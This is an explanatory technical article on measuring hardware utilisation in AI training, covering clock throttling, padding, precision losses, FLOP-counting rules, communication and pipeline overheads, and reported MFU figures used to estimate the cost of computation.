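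Surprisingly high figures can be checked against the chip's clock speed. One comparison puts NVIDIA chips at up to 93% of peak and the MI300X at about 45%. It probably comes from *AMD MI300X GPU Performance Analysis* (Ambati and Diep, 2025), a study by two researchers at the hardware company Celestial AI. The AMD figure fits the 47% from 2024, but the NVIDIA figure does not fit the other measurements. To sustain 93%, an H100 would have to average at least 1,702 MHz, well above the highest frequency that Pedersen and colleagues recorded. A short burst, small matrices or low-power inputs could produce such a number. The study could also be using a different definition of peak, since a chip whose matrix units do 93% of what is possible at 1,352 MHz reaches only 69% of its advertised peak. A price estimate for long training runs should not assume 93%.

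Sustained rates vary between machines with the same chip, because operators can set lower power limits. *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026) tested how these limits affect the clock speed of the H100, H200 and MI300X while training two image-recognition models. Limits below 400 watts had no effect on the MI300X. According to the paper, lost throughput may outweigh the energy saved on expensive chips. If a chip costs $3.60 an hour and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, cutting the chip's power by 200 watts saves 1.6 cents an hour, or 0.4% of the cost, so the price per FLOP rises if throughput drops by more than that. Someone who rents the chip at a fixed price gets the lower throughput but none of the savings.

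Vendors also sell similar chips with different power limits. AMD's MI355X can draw 1,400 watts and its MI350X 1,000, but the MI355X's dense 16-bit peak is only about 9% higher. In its brochure, AMD says the extra power lets the MI355X sustain higher performance with less throttling. If so, the 9% gap in peak performance understates how much faster the MI355X is in long runs.

### Tile padding

A chip also loses time on multiplications that contribute nothing to the answer. Each tile of the output has a fixed size, and when a matrix doesn't divide evenly into tiles, the software fills the last ones with zeros and the chip computes them in full. Engineers call this tile quantisation. For a tile with T rows, the effective number of rows is

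M_eff = ⌈M ÷ T⌉ × T

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The same applies to N and K. The chip performs 2 × M_eff × N_eff × K_eff operations, but only 2 × M × N × K of them are useful.

When a chip multiplies 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in tiles of 256 by 128, with K handled in steps of 64, there is no waste because all three sizes divide evenly into 4,096. If the matrices have 4,100 rows and columns, M rounds up to 4,352, N to 4,224 and K to 4,160, and the chip does 11% more work than the multiplication requires. Newer programs also group tiles into clusters and round up a second time, so even a matrix that fits its tiles exactly can need padding.

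Pedersen and colleagues measured this overhead on the H100 and GB200. For matrices with at least 4,096 rows and dimensions in multiples of 128, it averaged 2–3%, with a maximum of about 9%. For sizes chosen at random, it averaged around 5%, with a maximum of about 12%. Below 512 rows the overhead could exceed 50%, but such small matrices are rare when training large models. The overhead also depends on the tile size, which NVIDIA's library chooses. For TF32 on the GB200, the library used different programs than for the other formats, and the overhead at small sizes reached 33%.

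Padding has only a small effect on the price of computation in large models, but it affects how engineers should read hardware counters. Counters include the padded operations, which the formula for a matrix multiplication's FLOP leaves out. In 500 random multiplications on an H100 in FP16, utilisation estimated from counters differed from the true value by 1.9 percentage points on average, and was usually too high. The GB200's 55% may therefore slightly overstate useful work.

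### Losses in low precision

The share of peak that a chip sustains usually falls as the number format gets narrower. The H100 sustains 73% of its peak in BF16 and 65% in FP8, so switching to FP8 makes it only 1.78 times as fast, even though its peak doubles. On the MI300X in 2024, FP8 was only 1.6 times as fast as BF16.

The pattern continues in FP4. On the GB200, Pedersen and colleagues measured speedups over TF32 that were 89% of the nominal multiple in BF16, 82% in FP8 and 76% in NVFP4. The true NVFP4 price is therefore 31% higher than an analyst would estimate by dividing a measured TF32 price by eight, the nominal multiple.

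Some of the loss comes from the scaling factors that narrow formats need. Pedersen and colleagues count three 512-byte blocks of factors for a typical FP8 tile and twelve for a typical NVFP4 tile. This overhead matters most for small matrices, where NVFP4's advantage shrinks further. An FP8 multiplication also uses wider formats for part of its work. In the program that *FP8 GEMM Optimization on AMD CDNA4 Architecture* describes, the chip reads FP8 inputs, adds up the products in FP32 and writes the result in BF16, so the output takes as much memory traffic as in a BF16 multiplication.

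### AMD's "max-achievable" FLOPs

AMD has started to publish sustained rates alongside peak rates. In February 2025, Sander introduced "max-achievable FLOPs" (MAF), the highest throughput a chip can sustain at any of the matrix sizes tested. Sander says the gap between MAF and peak has widened on hardware designed for machine learning. The method specifies the test conditions, and each result includes the median clock frequency, so a reader can tell how much of the shortfall from peak comes from the clock.

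Sander also defends high boost clocks. Serving a language model to a few users at a time takes short bursts of computation, which a chip can run at a frequency it could not sustain for long. The highest clock is therefore a real capability, although it is little help in estimating the cost of a training run.

MAF has the same weakness as any figure for the best shape, since developers can't choose all of a real model's shapes to suit the chip. In October 2026, Sander added "typical attained FLOPs", or TAF, which covers a fixed set of matrix multiplications that AMD selects before the test. TAF is better for price estimates, but a buyer should check that AMD's set resembles the intended workload.

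For a price estimate, the right average rate across different shapes is total FLOP divided by total time, because customers pay for time. Suppose a model does half its FLOP on a shape that runs at 800 TFLOP/s and half on one that runs at 500. The slower half takes more time, so the average is 615 TFLOP/s, below the simple average of 650.

Some engineers divide a training run's throughput by the best matrix-multiplication rate they can measure, instead of by the peak, to see how much their software could still improve. On an H100, 400 TFLOP/s is 40% of the advertised peak but 51% of Chillee's 780. An analyst who applied the 51% to the advertised peak would make computation look a fifth cheaper than it is.

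### LINPACK and HPCG

Supercomputer operators have long published a measured rate next to the theoretical one. The TOP500 list ranks machines by LINPACK, a benchmark that solves a large system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. Most of the work is matrix multiplication, so LINPACK resembles the single-chip test, but it also involves communication across the whole machine. On the June 2025 list, El Capitan, which is built from MI300A chips, reached 1,742 PFLOP/s on LINPACK, 63% of its theoretical peak of 2,746 PFLOP/s.

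Percentages from the list need care because the operators who submit results choose how to calculate the peak. The reference page *peak flops* gives examples for the A100, whose maximum clock is 1,410 MHz. NVIDIA used 1,305 MHz, the clock the chip could sustain during LINPACK. HPE/Cray used to assume the base clock of 1,095 MHz, which lowers the theoretical peak by 22%, so a machine that reached 70% of its peak at the maximum clock would appear to reach 90%.

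The choice of arithmetic unit can matter even more. The Finnish supercomputer LUMI sustains about 380 PFLOP/s on LINPACK, which is 71% of its GPU partition's listed peak of 531.5 PFLOP/s. That peak assumes a clock of 1,600 MHz instead of the maximum 1,700, and it counts only the general-purpose units of LUMI's MI250X chips. Their matrix units can do 64-bit arithmetic twice as fast. If the peak is calculated from the matrix units at the maximum clock, as vendors do for AI chips, LUMI sustains only 34% of it.

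A newer version of LINPACK mostly uses 16-bit arithmetic, which makes it more relevant to AI. *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* ran it on a single MI300A. The rate rose with problem size and reached 61% of the FP16 matrix-multiplication rate measured with the same AMD library. If that library is no faster than the one that reached 565 TFLOP/s, the benchmark ran at no more than about 35% of the chip's advertised peak. On the older MI250X, the FP16 part of the benchmark did no useful work. The paper advises anyone comparing two generations of chips to check first that both can represent the benchmark's numbers in FP16.

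Another benchmark, High Performance Conjugate Gradients (HPCG), gives far lower results. It also solves linear equations, but its matrices are almost all zeros, and the software stores only the nonzero values. Each stored value typically takes 12 bytes, eight for the number and four for its position, and the chip uses it for one multiplication and one addition. Memory bandwidth therefore limits the speed. The MI300A's memory delivered 3.26 terabytes a second in the same paper's tests, enough for about 0.54 TFLOP/s at two operations per 12 bytes. That is less than 1% of the 61 TFLOP/s that the chip's general-purpose units can reach in 64-bit arithmetic.

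El Capitan's result fits this estimate. In June 2025 it reached 17.4 PFLOP/s on HPCG, or 0.6% of its theoretical peak. A FLOP on El Capitan costs 1.6 times the price based on that peak when running LINPACK, and about 158 times that price when running HPCG. Training a large neural network is much closer to LINPACK, because it uses each number many times after fetching it.

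## Calculating the utilisation of a training run and finding its losses

Engineers calculate the utilisation of a training run by multiplying the FLOP the model needs per token by the tokens processed per second, then dividing by the hardware's peak FLOP per second. Training software logs the token rate reliably, so most mistakes come from the FLOP count or the choice of peak.

### FLOP per token

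In the forward pass, the model predicts each token from the ones before it. This takes 2 FLOP per weight per token, one multiplication and one addition. In the backward pass, the software calculates how the error depends on each layer's inputs and on its weights. Each of these two calculations needs a matrix multiplication as large as the one in the forward pass, so the backward pass takes 4 FLOP per weight per token. Training repeats both passes, for a total of 6 FLOP per weight per token.

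Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, also compare each token with other tokens in the text. This step, called attention, multiplies tokens by tokens instead of by weights, so the factor of 6 leaves it out. Patel and colleagues use a formula that includes both parts:

FLOP per token = 6 × N + 12 × L × W × S × D

N is the number of parameters, excluding the input embedding. L is the number of layers, W is the number of attention heads times the size of each, and S is the length of the text in tokens. D is the share of all possible token pairs that the model compares. Comparing one token with S others takes 2 × W × S FLOP, and combining their information takes the same again, for a total of 4 × W × S. Including the backward pass triples this, which gives the factor of 12.

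Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and about 7.5 billion parameters without the input embedding. On texts of 4,096 tokens, training takes about 45 billion FLOP per token for the weights, and attention adds 6.4 billion if the model compares every token with every other. Many analysts leave attention out, which makes little difference to the total at this length.

Counting only the FLOP from a model's weights greatly underestimates the computation on long texts, where attention accounts for most of it. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports both TFLOP/s and tokens per second for its benchmarks, and dividing the first by the second gives the FLOP per token. For Qwen3-235B on GB300 chips, this is 148 billion on texts of 4,096 tokens and 739 billion on texts of 131,072. The weights account for about 129 billion in both cases, so attention's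 share rises from 13% to 83%. The chips delivered 18% more FLOP/s on the long texts but processed 76% fewer tokens per second. A buyer who pays by the chip-hour would therefore pay less per FLOP on long texts but much more per token.

Many recent models are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. For these models, N must be the number of active parameters, those that a token passes through. NVIDIA gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which has 685 billion parameters in total and 37 billion active. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 501.3 billion in total and 23.4 billion active. Using the total for either model would inflate the FLOP count about 20-fold. An error of that size is easy to notice because it produces a utilisation above 100%, but in a model where half the parameters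 are active, the result could look plausible. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, uses the active count, or the total if the active count is missing.

The input embedding is a table in which the model looks up a list of numbers for each token, which takes no multiplication. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, the table holds 0.52 billion parameters, so including them when calculating the FLOPs of an 8-billion-parameter model overstates the count by about 7%. Patel and colleagues made this mistake in their test software, then corrected it and reran their benchmarks.

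Language models normally use causal attention, which compares each token only with earlier ones, so D is about 0.5. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that the 2020 formula from Kaplan and colleagues fits causal attention, while the 2021 formula from Narayanan and colleagues counts all pairs of tokens, including those that causal attention excludes. Some models compare each token only with a window of recent ones, which makes D smaller still.

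### A worked example

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, contains all the figures needed to calculate the run's utilisation in full. DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips but the same BF16 peak of 989 TFLOP/s. The run processed 272.8 billion tokens a day.

1. Dividing by 86,400 seconds gives 3.16 million tokens per second.
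2. Dividing by 2,048 chips gives 1,542 tokens per second per chip.
3. At 6 × 37 billion = 222 billion FLOP per token, each chip delivers 342 TFLOP/s.
4. Dividing by 989 gives an MFU of 34.6%.

DeepSeek reports higher figures because it includes attention. Its MFU is 38.94% when counting only the token pairs that causal attention uses and 43.73% when counting all pairs.

| What the count includes | FLOP per token (billion) | TFLOP/s per chip | MFU |
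|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 222 | 342 | 34.6% |
| Weights and causal attention | 250 | 385 | 38.9% |
| Weights and all token pairs | 280 | 432 | 43.7% |

The reported figures also provide a check on the parameter count. The two attention counts differ by 47 TFLOP/s, which is half of full attention, so full attention accounts for 94 TFLOP/s. Subtracting this from the count that includes full attention leaves 338 TFLOP/s for the weights. That implies 36.5 billion parameters, very close to the stated 37 billion.

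The same check implies about 61 billion FLOP per token for full attention in DeepSeek-V3. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), like many other sources, uses the width of the model in place of W in the attention term. For DeepSeek-V3, with 61 layers and a width of about 7,000, that gives only 21 billion at 4,096 tokens. The shortcut works when the attention heads together are as wide as the model, but those of DeepSeek-V3 are much wider.

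All three rows of the table can give a correct cost estimate, provided the FLOP total and the MFU follow the same counting rule. At the measured speed, DeepSeek needed about 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens. An analyst who estimates the FLOP from the weights alone and divides by 34.6% of peak gets this number. Dividing the same FLOP by 38.9% of peak gives 160,000 chip-hours, and dividing by 43.7% gives 143,000, which is 21% too low. Estimating from tokens per second avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on any counting rule.

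### Recomputation and HFU

During the forward pass, a model produces intermediate results that the backward pass needs later. Storing them all can take more memory than the chip has, so engineers often store only some and recompute the rest, a technique called activation checkpointing.

Hardware FLOPs utilisation (HFU) includes recomputed operations, which MFU leaves out. If a run recomputes the whole forward pass, the chip performs 8 FLOP per weight instead of 6, so HFU is a third higher than MFU. MFU is the right measure for pricing because the customer wants a trained model and gains nothing from repeated work.

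Pedersen and colleagues describe an 8-billion-parameter model for generating images and video, running on 256 GB200 chips, whose MFU was reported as 26% while hardware counters showed 34%. The formula had left out recomputation, and including it raised the reported figure to 33%. The researchers treat this as a correction and still call the result MFU, but by the usual definitions 26% was already the MFU and 33% is the HFU. Using 33% in a price estimate would make useful computation look 21% cheaper than it was.

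FlashAttention, the usual software for attention, works on small blocks and recomputes the comparison scores in the backward pass to avoid storing them. *Better Models, Faster Training* (2026) therefore counts the backward pass of attention as 2.5 times the forward pass instead of the usual two, which raises the operations in attention by a sixth. For Qwen3-235B, that would put HFU about 2% above MFU on short texts and 14% above it on long ones, even without any other recomputation.

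The gap between HFU and MFU also depends on how much memory a chip has. To train DeepSeek-V3, NVIDIA recomputed four kinds of intermediate result on H100s with 80 GB each, but only one on GB200s with 192 GB. Two chips with the same HFU can therefore do different amounts of useful work.

### Errors in the count

New model designs often break the software that counts FLOP. Pedersen and colleagues found this in a job that trained a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 288 GPUs. The software reported an MFU of 54.27%, which made the job look like one of the most efficient in the fleet, but hardware counters showed 25.58%.

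The model compressed each token from 2,048 numbers to 512 before sending it to the experts, so the experts' matrices were much smaller than usual. The software used the full 2,048 in its calculation and overstated the FLOP about threefold. The corrected MFU was 18.45%, so computation in this job cost 2.9 times as much as the original figure implied. The corrected MFU is still seven percentage points below the counter reading. Padding or recomputation, which counters include, could explain part of the difference.

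A second error affected models that mix attention layers with other kinds, including Mamba layers, which process text without comparing every pair of tokens. The software counted every layer as if it contained attention and a standard dense network, so it reported a utilisation of 24.51% when the counters showed 15.56%. After the engineers gave each layer type its own formula, later runs of a similar model reported about 18%, within one point of the counters.

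These errors affected 82 of the 608 jobs behind the mean MFU of 25.1% reported earlier. The counters gave a mean of 25.0%, so the average seems sound even though some individual figures were badly wrong.

The time in the calculation can also be wrong. For TPUs, *CCL-Bench 1.0* divides the model's FLOP by the time spent running operations that involve FLOP, which leaves out periods when the chip was waiting or doing other work. The result is useful for judging how well the programs run, but a price estimate needs the whole elapsed time because the customer pays for all of it.

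### Hardware counters

The counter-based metric that exposed these errors needs no information about the model. Pedersen and colleagues call it Overall FLOP Utilization (OFU):

OFU = share of cycles in which the matrix units are active × actual clock ÷ maximum clock

If an H100's matrix units are active in half of all cycles and its clock averages 1,464 MHz, which is 80% of its 1,830 MHz maximum, its OFU is 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%. The first factor reflects idle time in the matrix units, and the second reflects the slower clock.

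OFU is less accurate on real jobs than on the single matrix multiplications described earlier. About 79% of the 608 jobs had an OFU within ten points of their reported MFU, and nearly 7% had a gap of more than 20 points. For groups of jobs with at least 768 GPUs, the two measures agreed to within five points on average. Errors in MFU caused part of the disagreement in the other jobs. When Pedersen and colleagues removed the 82 affected jobs, the correlation between the two measures rose from 0.53 to 0.78.

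OFU leaves out arithmetic on the general-purpose units, which makes almost no difference to the total. A more serious limitation is that the counters register all work by the matrix units, useful or not. They include recomputed operations and would also include steps that a job repeats after a crash. OFU is therefore closer to HFU than to MFU.

The counters also don't record the number format. An OFU of 30% on a GB200 means 750 TFLOP/s if all the work is in BF16 and 3,000 if it is all in NVFP4. To calculate a price per FLOP from OFU, an analyst has to know how much work the job did in each format.

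The clock reading adds a little noise because it is taken at a single moment, while the activity counter is an average. In a 50-minute test with a reading every 30 seconds, this caused an error of at most about 0.2 percentage points, which is too small to matter for price estimates.

### The peak in mixed-precision training

Many training runs use several number formats, each with its own peak. One convention is to divide the achieved FLOP/s by the BF16 peak whatever the formats used. *CCL-Bench 1.0* does this for every run, and DeepSeek did it for DeepSeek-V3, although it trained the model largely in FP8. DeepSeek-V3's utilisation of 38.9% would be 19.5% against the FP8 peak of 1,979 TFLOP/s.

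This convention is convenient for prices because it makes utilisation proportional to FLOP/s on a given chip, but it can produce surprisingly high percentages. NVIDIA measured 1,850 TFLOP/s on a B200 in NVFP4 training, which is 82% of the chip's BF16 peak. Someone who took that as evidence of very efficient software and applied the 82% to a BF16 run would severely understate the cost.

Pedersen and colleagues instead calculate an effective peak from the mix of formats:

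effective peak = total FLOP ÷ (FLOP in each format ÷ that format's peak, added up)

The effective peak is the speed the chip would reach if it ran each part of the work at the peak for that part's number format. If a GB200 does half its FLOP in NVFP4, a quarter in FP8 and a quarter in BF16, with peaks of 10,000, 5,000 and 2,500 TFLOP/s, its effective peak is 5,000 TFLOP/s. A simple weighted average would give 6,875, which is too high because it ignores the extra time spent in the slower formats.

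If that chip delivers 1,000 TFLOP/s, its utilisation is 20%. If engineers then switch all the work to BF16 and the speed stays the same, utilisation rises to 40%, although the price per FLOP hasn't changed. In the run on 6,144 GB200s described earlier, which Pedersen and colleagues followed for 711 hours, OFU and MFU likewise rose during the BF16 periods.

The constant throughput suggests that the speed of the matrix units did not limit the run. NVIDIA's benchmarks show a milder version of the same effect. Training DeepSeek-V3 on GB200s ran at 857 TFLOP/s in BF16 and 1,048 in FP8, a gain of 22%, although FP8 doubles the peak. If FP8 had doubled the speed of every matrix multiplication and changed nothing else, those multiplications would have taken only about 36% of the time in the BF16 run. The real share is probably somewhat higher, since FP8 falls short of doubling the speed and adds conversion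 steps, but much of the time still went to something other than matrix multiplication.

### Memory-limited operations

The roofline model estimates how fast an operation can run from two limits: how quickly the chip can do the arithmetic and how quickly memory can supply the data. In the form used by *AccelOpt* (2025), a paper on optimising programs for Amazon's Trainium chips, the shortest possible time is the largest of several terms. With one kind of arithmetic unit, it reduces to

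time = the larger of (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth) and (FLOP ÷ peak FLOP/s)

An H100 can perform 989 trillion FLOP per second in BF16 and read 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its main memory. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 295 FLOP per byte. An operation with a lower arithmetic intensity (FLOP performed per byte moved to or from memory) can't reach the peak, however good the software is.

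Multiplying two 8,192 by 8,192 matrices is well above the threshold. The arithmetic takes at least 1.11 milliseconds, while moving the three matrices takes about 0.12 milliseconds. Adding two matrices is far below it. For each addition, the chip reads two 2-byte numbers and writes one, so it does one FLOP for every six bytes. Memory bandwidth limits the chip to 0.56 TFLOP/s, or 0.06% of the BF16 peak. Normalisation and activation functions, which transformers apply in every layer, have similarly low intensities. Engineers reduce the loss by fusing several of these steps into one program, so that intermediate results stay on the chip.

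Matrix multiplication can also fall below the threshold when one of the matrices is small. NVIDIA reports that each expert in DeepSeek-V3 handles about 128 tokens at a time. In BF16, each weight takes up two bytes and is used in 128 multiplications and 128 additions, which gives at most 128 FLOP per byte. This would limit an H100 to about 430 TFLOP/s, 43% of its peak, before any other loss.

Mixture-of-experts models need far fewer FLOP per token than ordinary models of the same size, but each FLOP tends to cost more. Matrix multiplications take about 70% of the running time in Llama 3 405B, which has no experts, but under 50% in DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model. Sorting tokens and sending them to the right experts takes about 9% of the time in each layer, even after optimisation.

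### Communication between chips

Large models don't fit on one chip, so engineers divide the work among many chips that have to exchange results. The time spent on this exchange depends on what they divide. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* estimates a loss of 10–15% on 64 GPUs when each GPU stores part of the weights and collects the rest as needed. It also warns that network congestion can slow a job two- to threefold when its servers are assigned at random on a 512-GPU cluster.

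Spreading experts over many chips is more demanding, because every layer has to send tokens out and collect the results. NVIDIA found that this exchange can take up to 60% of training time in models like DeepSeek-V3 without optimisation. NVIDIA divided the experts among groups of 64 GPUs. A group of H100s spans eight servers, and with standard software the exchange would take nearly half of each training step. A group of GB200s fits within a rack of 72 GPUs joined by fast links, which mostly removes the bottleneck.

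Engineers can hide much of the remaining delay by letting chips compute and communicate at the same time. NVIDIA reports that this cut the visible share of expert communication from 30–40% of each step to under 5%. But on AMD's older MI210, the overlap slowed the computation by 11.3% on average and by up to 23%, according to *Characterizing Compute-Communication Overlap in GPU-Accelerated Distributed Deep Learning* (2025), although training still became faster overall. In its run, DeepSeek also used up to 20 of the processors on each H800 for communication, which made them unavailable for arithmetic.

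Communication can be the main source of lost utilisation even on a well-built system. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), about the Swiss language model Apertus, describes it as the main bottleneck once the training software was correct and stable. One cause was many small exchanges, which the team combined into fewer, larger ones.

Sometimes a simple mistake causes low utilisation. Pedersen and colleagues noticed a low OFU in a run training a robotics model on 256 H100s. Someone had left a debugging option on, which made the software check every exchange between GPUs by sending extra messages through the servers' CPUs. Removing the option raised OFU 2.5-fold, which means the team had been paying about 2.5 times as much as necessary for its computation.

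### Pipeline idle time

Another way to divide a model is to give each group of chips some of its layers, so that data passes from group to group as on an assembly line. The later groups have nothing to do at the start of a step, and the earlier groups run out of work at the end. Engineers call this idle time the pipeline bubble. In a simple pipeline with p stages, where the software splits each batch into m parts, its share of the time is

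(p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1)

With four stages and 12 parts, the chips are idle 20% of the time, within the 15–25% range that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives for four stages. With 60 parts, idle time drops to about 5%, but each part is smaller, which can make the matrix multiplications less efficient.

DeepSeek used a more elaborate schedule that overlaps different parts of the work. Each training step took 19.93 seconds, and the bubble took 2.06 seconds of that, or about 10%. Without the bubble, the run's MFU by the causal count would have been about 43% instead of 39%. Updating the weights at the end of each step took only 0.29 seconds.

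### Launch gaps

A server's CPU starts each program, or kernel, that the GPU runs, and each start takes the CPU several microseconds. If a kernel runs for only a few microseconds, the CPU can't start the next one in time and the GPU is idle between kernels.

Faster GPUs make launch delays a bigger problem, because they finish each kernel sooner while the CPU takes just as long to launch the next one. Mixture-of-experts models and narrow number formats also add many small kernels. NVIDIA found that launch delays became the main constraint when training DeepSeek-V3 on GB200s, whose fast links had removed the communication bottleneck. One remedy is to record a sequence of kernels and start them all with a single command. Applying this to part of the model made training 10% faster but used about 7 GB more memory per GPU.

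General-purpose training software adds to the delay. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ForgeTrain*, traced one multiplication in NVIDIA's Megatron-LM through seven layers of Python code before it reached the GPU. They had an AI coding agent write separate training software for each of seven combinations of model and hardware. MFU was 4.7% to 33.2% higher than with the standard software. The gains came from many kinds of optimisation, including shorter launch delays. A 33.2% gain would cut the price per useful FLOP on the same chips by a quarter.

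### Reduced clocks and the Chopper breakdown

Chips lower their clock speeds under heavy load to stay within their power limits. *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (2025) found that differences in airflow and power delivery make some GPUs in a system hotter than others, which slows them down more. Chips that share a training step have to wait for one another, so a few hot ones can slow the rest.

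Kurzynski, Aga and Wu (2025), in *Chopper*, measured how much each kind of loss contributes. They trained Llama 3 8B in BF16 on one server with eight MI300Xs. Each GPU stored part of the weights and collected the rest from the others layer by layer. For each matrix multiplication and attention step, they started from the time it would take at the chip's peak and explained the longer actual time with four factors:

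actual time = time at peak × padding × idle matrix units × overlap × clock

A factor of 1 means no loss. Because the factors multiply, their combined effect is larger than the sum of the separate losses. Suppose the padding factor is 1 and the others are 1.25, 1.10 and 1.45. The operation then takes about twice as long as it would at peak, so utilisation is about 50%. Removing only the clock loss (1.45) would raise utilisation to 73%, while removing only the overlap loss (1.10) would raise it to 55%.

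| Factor | Calculation | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | FLOP performed ÷ FLOP required | Visible in only one operation, at the smallest batch size |
| Idle matrix units | 1 ÷ measured utilisation of the matrix units | Particularly high in attention, which mixes in other arithmetic |
| Overlap | Time with 50% overlap ÷ time with none | Shrinks with larger batches and longer texts |
| Clock | Actual time ÷ time at the maximum clock, divided by the overlap factor | Largest factor, especially in matrix multiplications |

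The reduced clock was the largest single cause of the gap, ahead of idle matrix units, overlap and launch gaps. Software strongly affected the clock speed. Kurzynski and colleagues compared two versions of the PyTorch component that distributes the weights, and with the newer one the GPUs ran at clocks 20–25% higher while drawing almost the same power. They suspect that the newer version's more predictable use of memory made power consumption steadier, but they did not test this directly. If a step speeds up in proportion to the clock, a 20% increase lowers the price of its computation by 17%.

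Launch gaps mattered less than in NVIDIA's tests. They occurred mainly at the beginning and end of each training step, while the GPUs waited for the first weights or the last exchanges. Their total duration hardly changed with batch size, so they took up a larger share of short steps. This was one reason training with a single text per GPU was about 30% slower than with larger batches. Another was a poorly optimised attention program, whose backward pass took longer for one text than for two.

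The split between the overlap and clock factors is uncertain. Reading the hardware counters forces kernels to run one at a time, so Kurzynski and colleagues estimated the effect of overlap from separate timings. Any error in that estimate changes the clock factor in the opposite direction. Overlap can also lower the clock. In inference tests on NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks, *DWDP* (2026) found that tightly packed computation and communication made attention take 23% longer while the clock fell by 20%. The slower clock, which the paper attributes to power limits, was enough to explain the whole delay.

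The ranking may not apply to large clusters. Eight GPUs in one server need no pipeline or network between servers, and the MI300X sustains an unusually small share of its peak even on plain matrix multiplication. NVIDIA's benchmark of Qwen3-235B on 256 H100s ran at 320 TFLOP/s per GPU in BF16, so each FLOP took 3.1 times as long as at peak. In the earlier test of continuous matrix multiplication, the H100's reduced clock accounted for a factor of 1.35. The clock was probably higher in the training run, since chips that often wait for data draw less power. The other losses in that run would then together account for a factor of at least 2.3, considerably more than the clock.

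## Choosing a utilisation rate for a chip family

An analyst pricing someone else's computation rarely knows the run's token rate, and usually has to borrow a utilisation figure from a similar run. Utilisation depends less on the chip family than on the model, the software and the scale of the run. Developers of language models report anything from 19% to 56% on NVIDIA's H100 alone. The analyst should therefore prioritise matching the type of job over matching the chip.

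### Reported training runs

Two older training runs still influence most assumptions about utilisation. Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from 2022, reached an MFU of 46% on TPU v4 chips, and Meta's Llama 3 405B reached 38–43% on H100s in 2024. In *Reproducible MFU optimization techniques to boost your training efficiency* (2025), Lowman, Costello and colleagues at the cloud provider Lambda cite both runs in support of an industry norm of 35–45%. They also ran their own tests on Blackwell chips.

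Runs from 2025 and 2026 cover more kinds of chip and model. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes a 718-billion-parameter model that Huawei trained on about 6,000 of its own Ascend chips. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) tests new software from the Allen Institute for AI on up to 512 B300s. Three smaller projects also give figures. *Mecellem Models* (2026) covers two small models adapted to Turkish legal text on a Spanish supercomputer, *Deep Ignorance* (2025) studies filtering training data for safety, and *EvoSkillRec* (2026) gives a measurement for a video recommender on A800s, the Chinese-market version of the A100.

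The TFLOP/s column is MFU times the chip's dense BF16 peak.

| Chip | Model and source | Chips, number format | MFU | TFLOP/s per chip | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v4 | PaLM 540B, cited by Lowman and colleagues | 6,144, BF16 | 46% | 127 | Weights and attention |
| A800 | Video recommender, *EvoSkillRec* | 6, BF16 | 1.4% | 4.5 | Profiled operations; time includes data loading |
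| H100 | Llama 3 405B, cited by Lowman and colleagues | up to 16,384, BF16 | 38–43% | 375–425 | Range during pretraining |
| H800 | DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek | 2,048, largely FP8 | 39% | 385 | Weights and causal attention |
| H100 | Qwen3-235B, NVIDIA benchmark | 256, BF16 | 32% | 320 | Weights and attention |
| H100 | Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, *Mecellem Models* | up to 400, BF16 | 19–21% | 185–205 | Medians, without checkpointing and validation |
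| H100 | Research models, *Deep Ignorance* | BF16 | 56% | 558 | Observed FLOP/s, averaged over runs |
| B200 | Llama 3.1 8B, Lowman and colleagues | 8, BF16 | 44% default, 55% tuned | 1,000; 1,245 | Weights and all token pairs |
| B200 | Llama 3.1 70B, Lowman and colleagues | 16, BF16 | 24% default, 50% tuned | 536; 1,130 | Weights and all token pairs |
| B300 | 13B to 296B total parameters, Tao and colleagues | 16–512, BF16 | 34–40% | 768–903 | Best rates, random routing |
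| B300 | 1.2T total parameters, Tao and colleagues | 512, FP8 variant | 38% | 858 | Best rate, random routing |
| GB300 | Beam, Reflection AI | 6,144, mostly BF16 | 21% steady, 18% with restarts | 470; 405 | Weights only |
| Ascend | Pangu Ultra MoE, Huawei | about 6,000 | 30% | – | MFU as Huawei reports it |

Huawei sells several versions of its Ascend 910B chip with different peaks, so the 30% does not translate into a single rate in TFLOP/s.

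Some of the highest utilisation percentages fall under a stricter count. Lowman and colleagues' formula includes all token pairs. Counting only the pairs that causal attention uses lowers their 55% for the 8-billion-parameter model to about 49%. They also report that utilisation rises towards 60% on texts of up to 32,768 tokens. By the causal count, 60% at that length would be 44%, so the apparent improvement on long texts probably comes from the counting rule.

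The 56% utilisation in *Deep Ignorance* is surprisingly high for an H100, which sustains 73–79% of its peak on matrix multiplication alone. *Deep Ignorance* derives the figure from the FLOP/s observed during training. If that rate includes a full recomputed forward pass, only three quarters of it is useful computation. Utilisation would then be 42% of peak, which would match Llama 3. A cautious analyst would not use 56% as the typical figure for an H100.

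### Beam's low percentage and high speed

Reflection AI pretrained Beam at a steady 21% MFU, about half of Llama 3's figure, but Beam's chips were faster in absolute terms. Reflection AI uses a peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s, so 21% is about 470 TFLOP/s, or 48% of an H100's peak. Slow periods after restarts lowered the average over all executed steps to 18%, or about 405 TFLOP/s. Applying the 21% to a GB200's peak of 2,500 TFLOP/s would overstate the speed by 11%.

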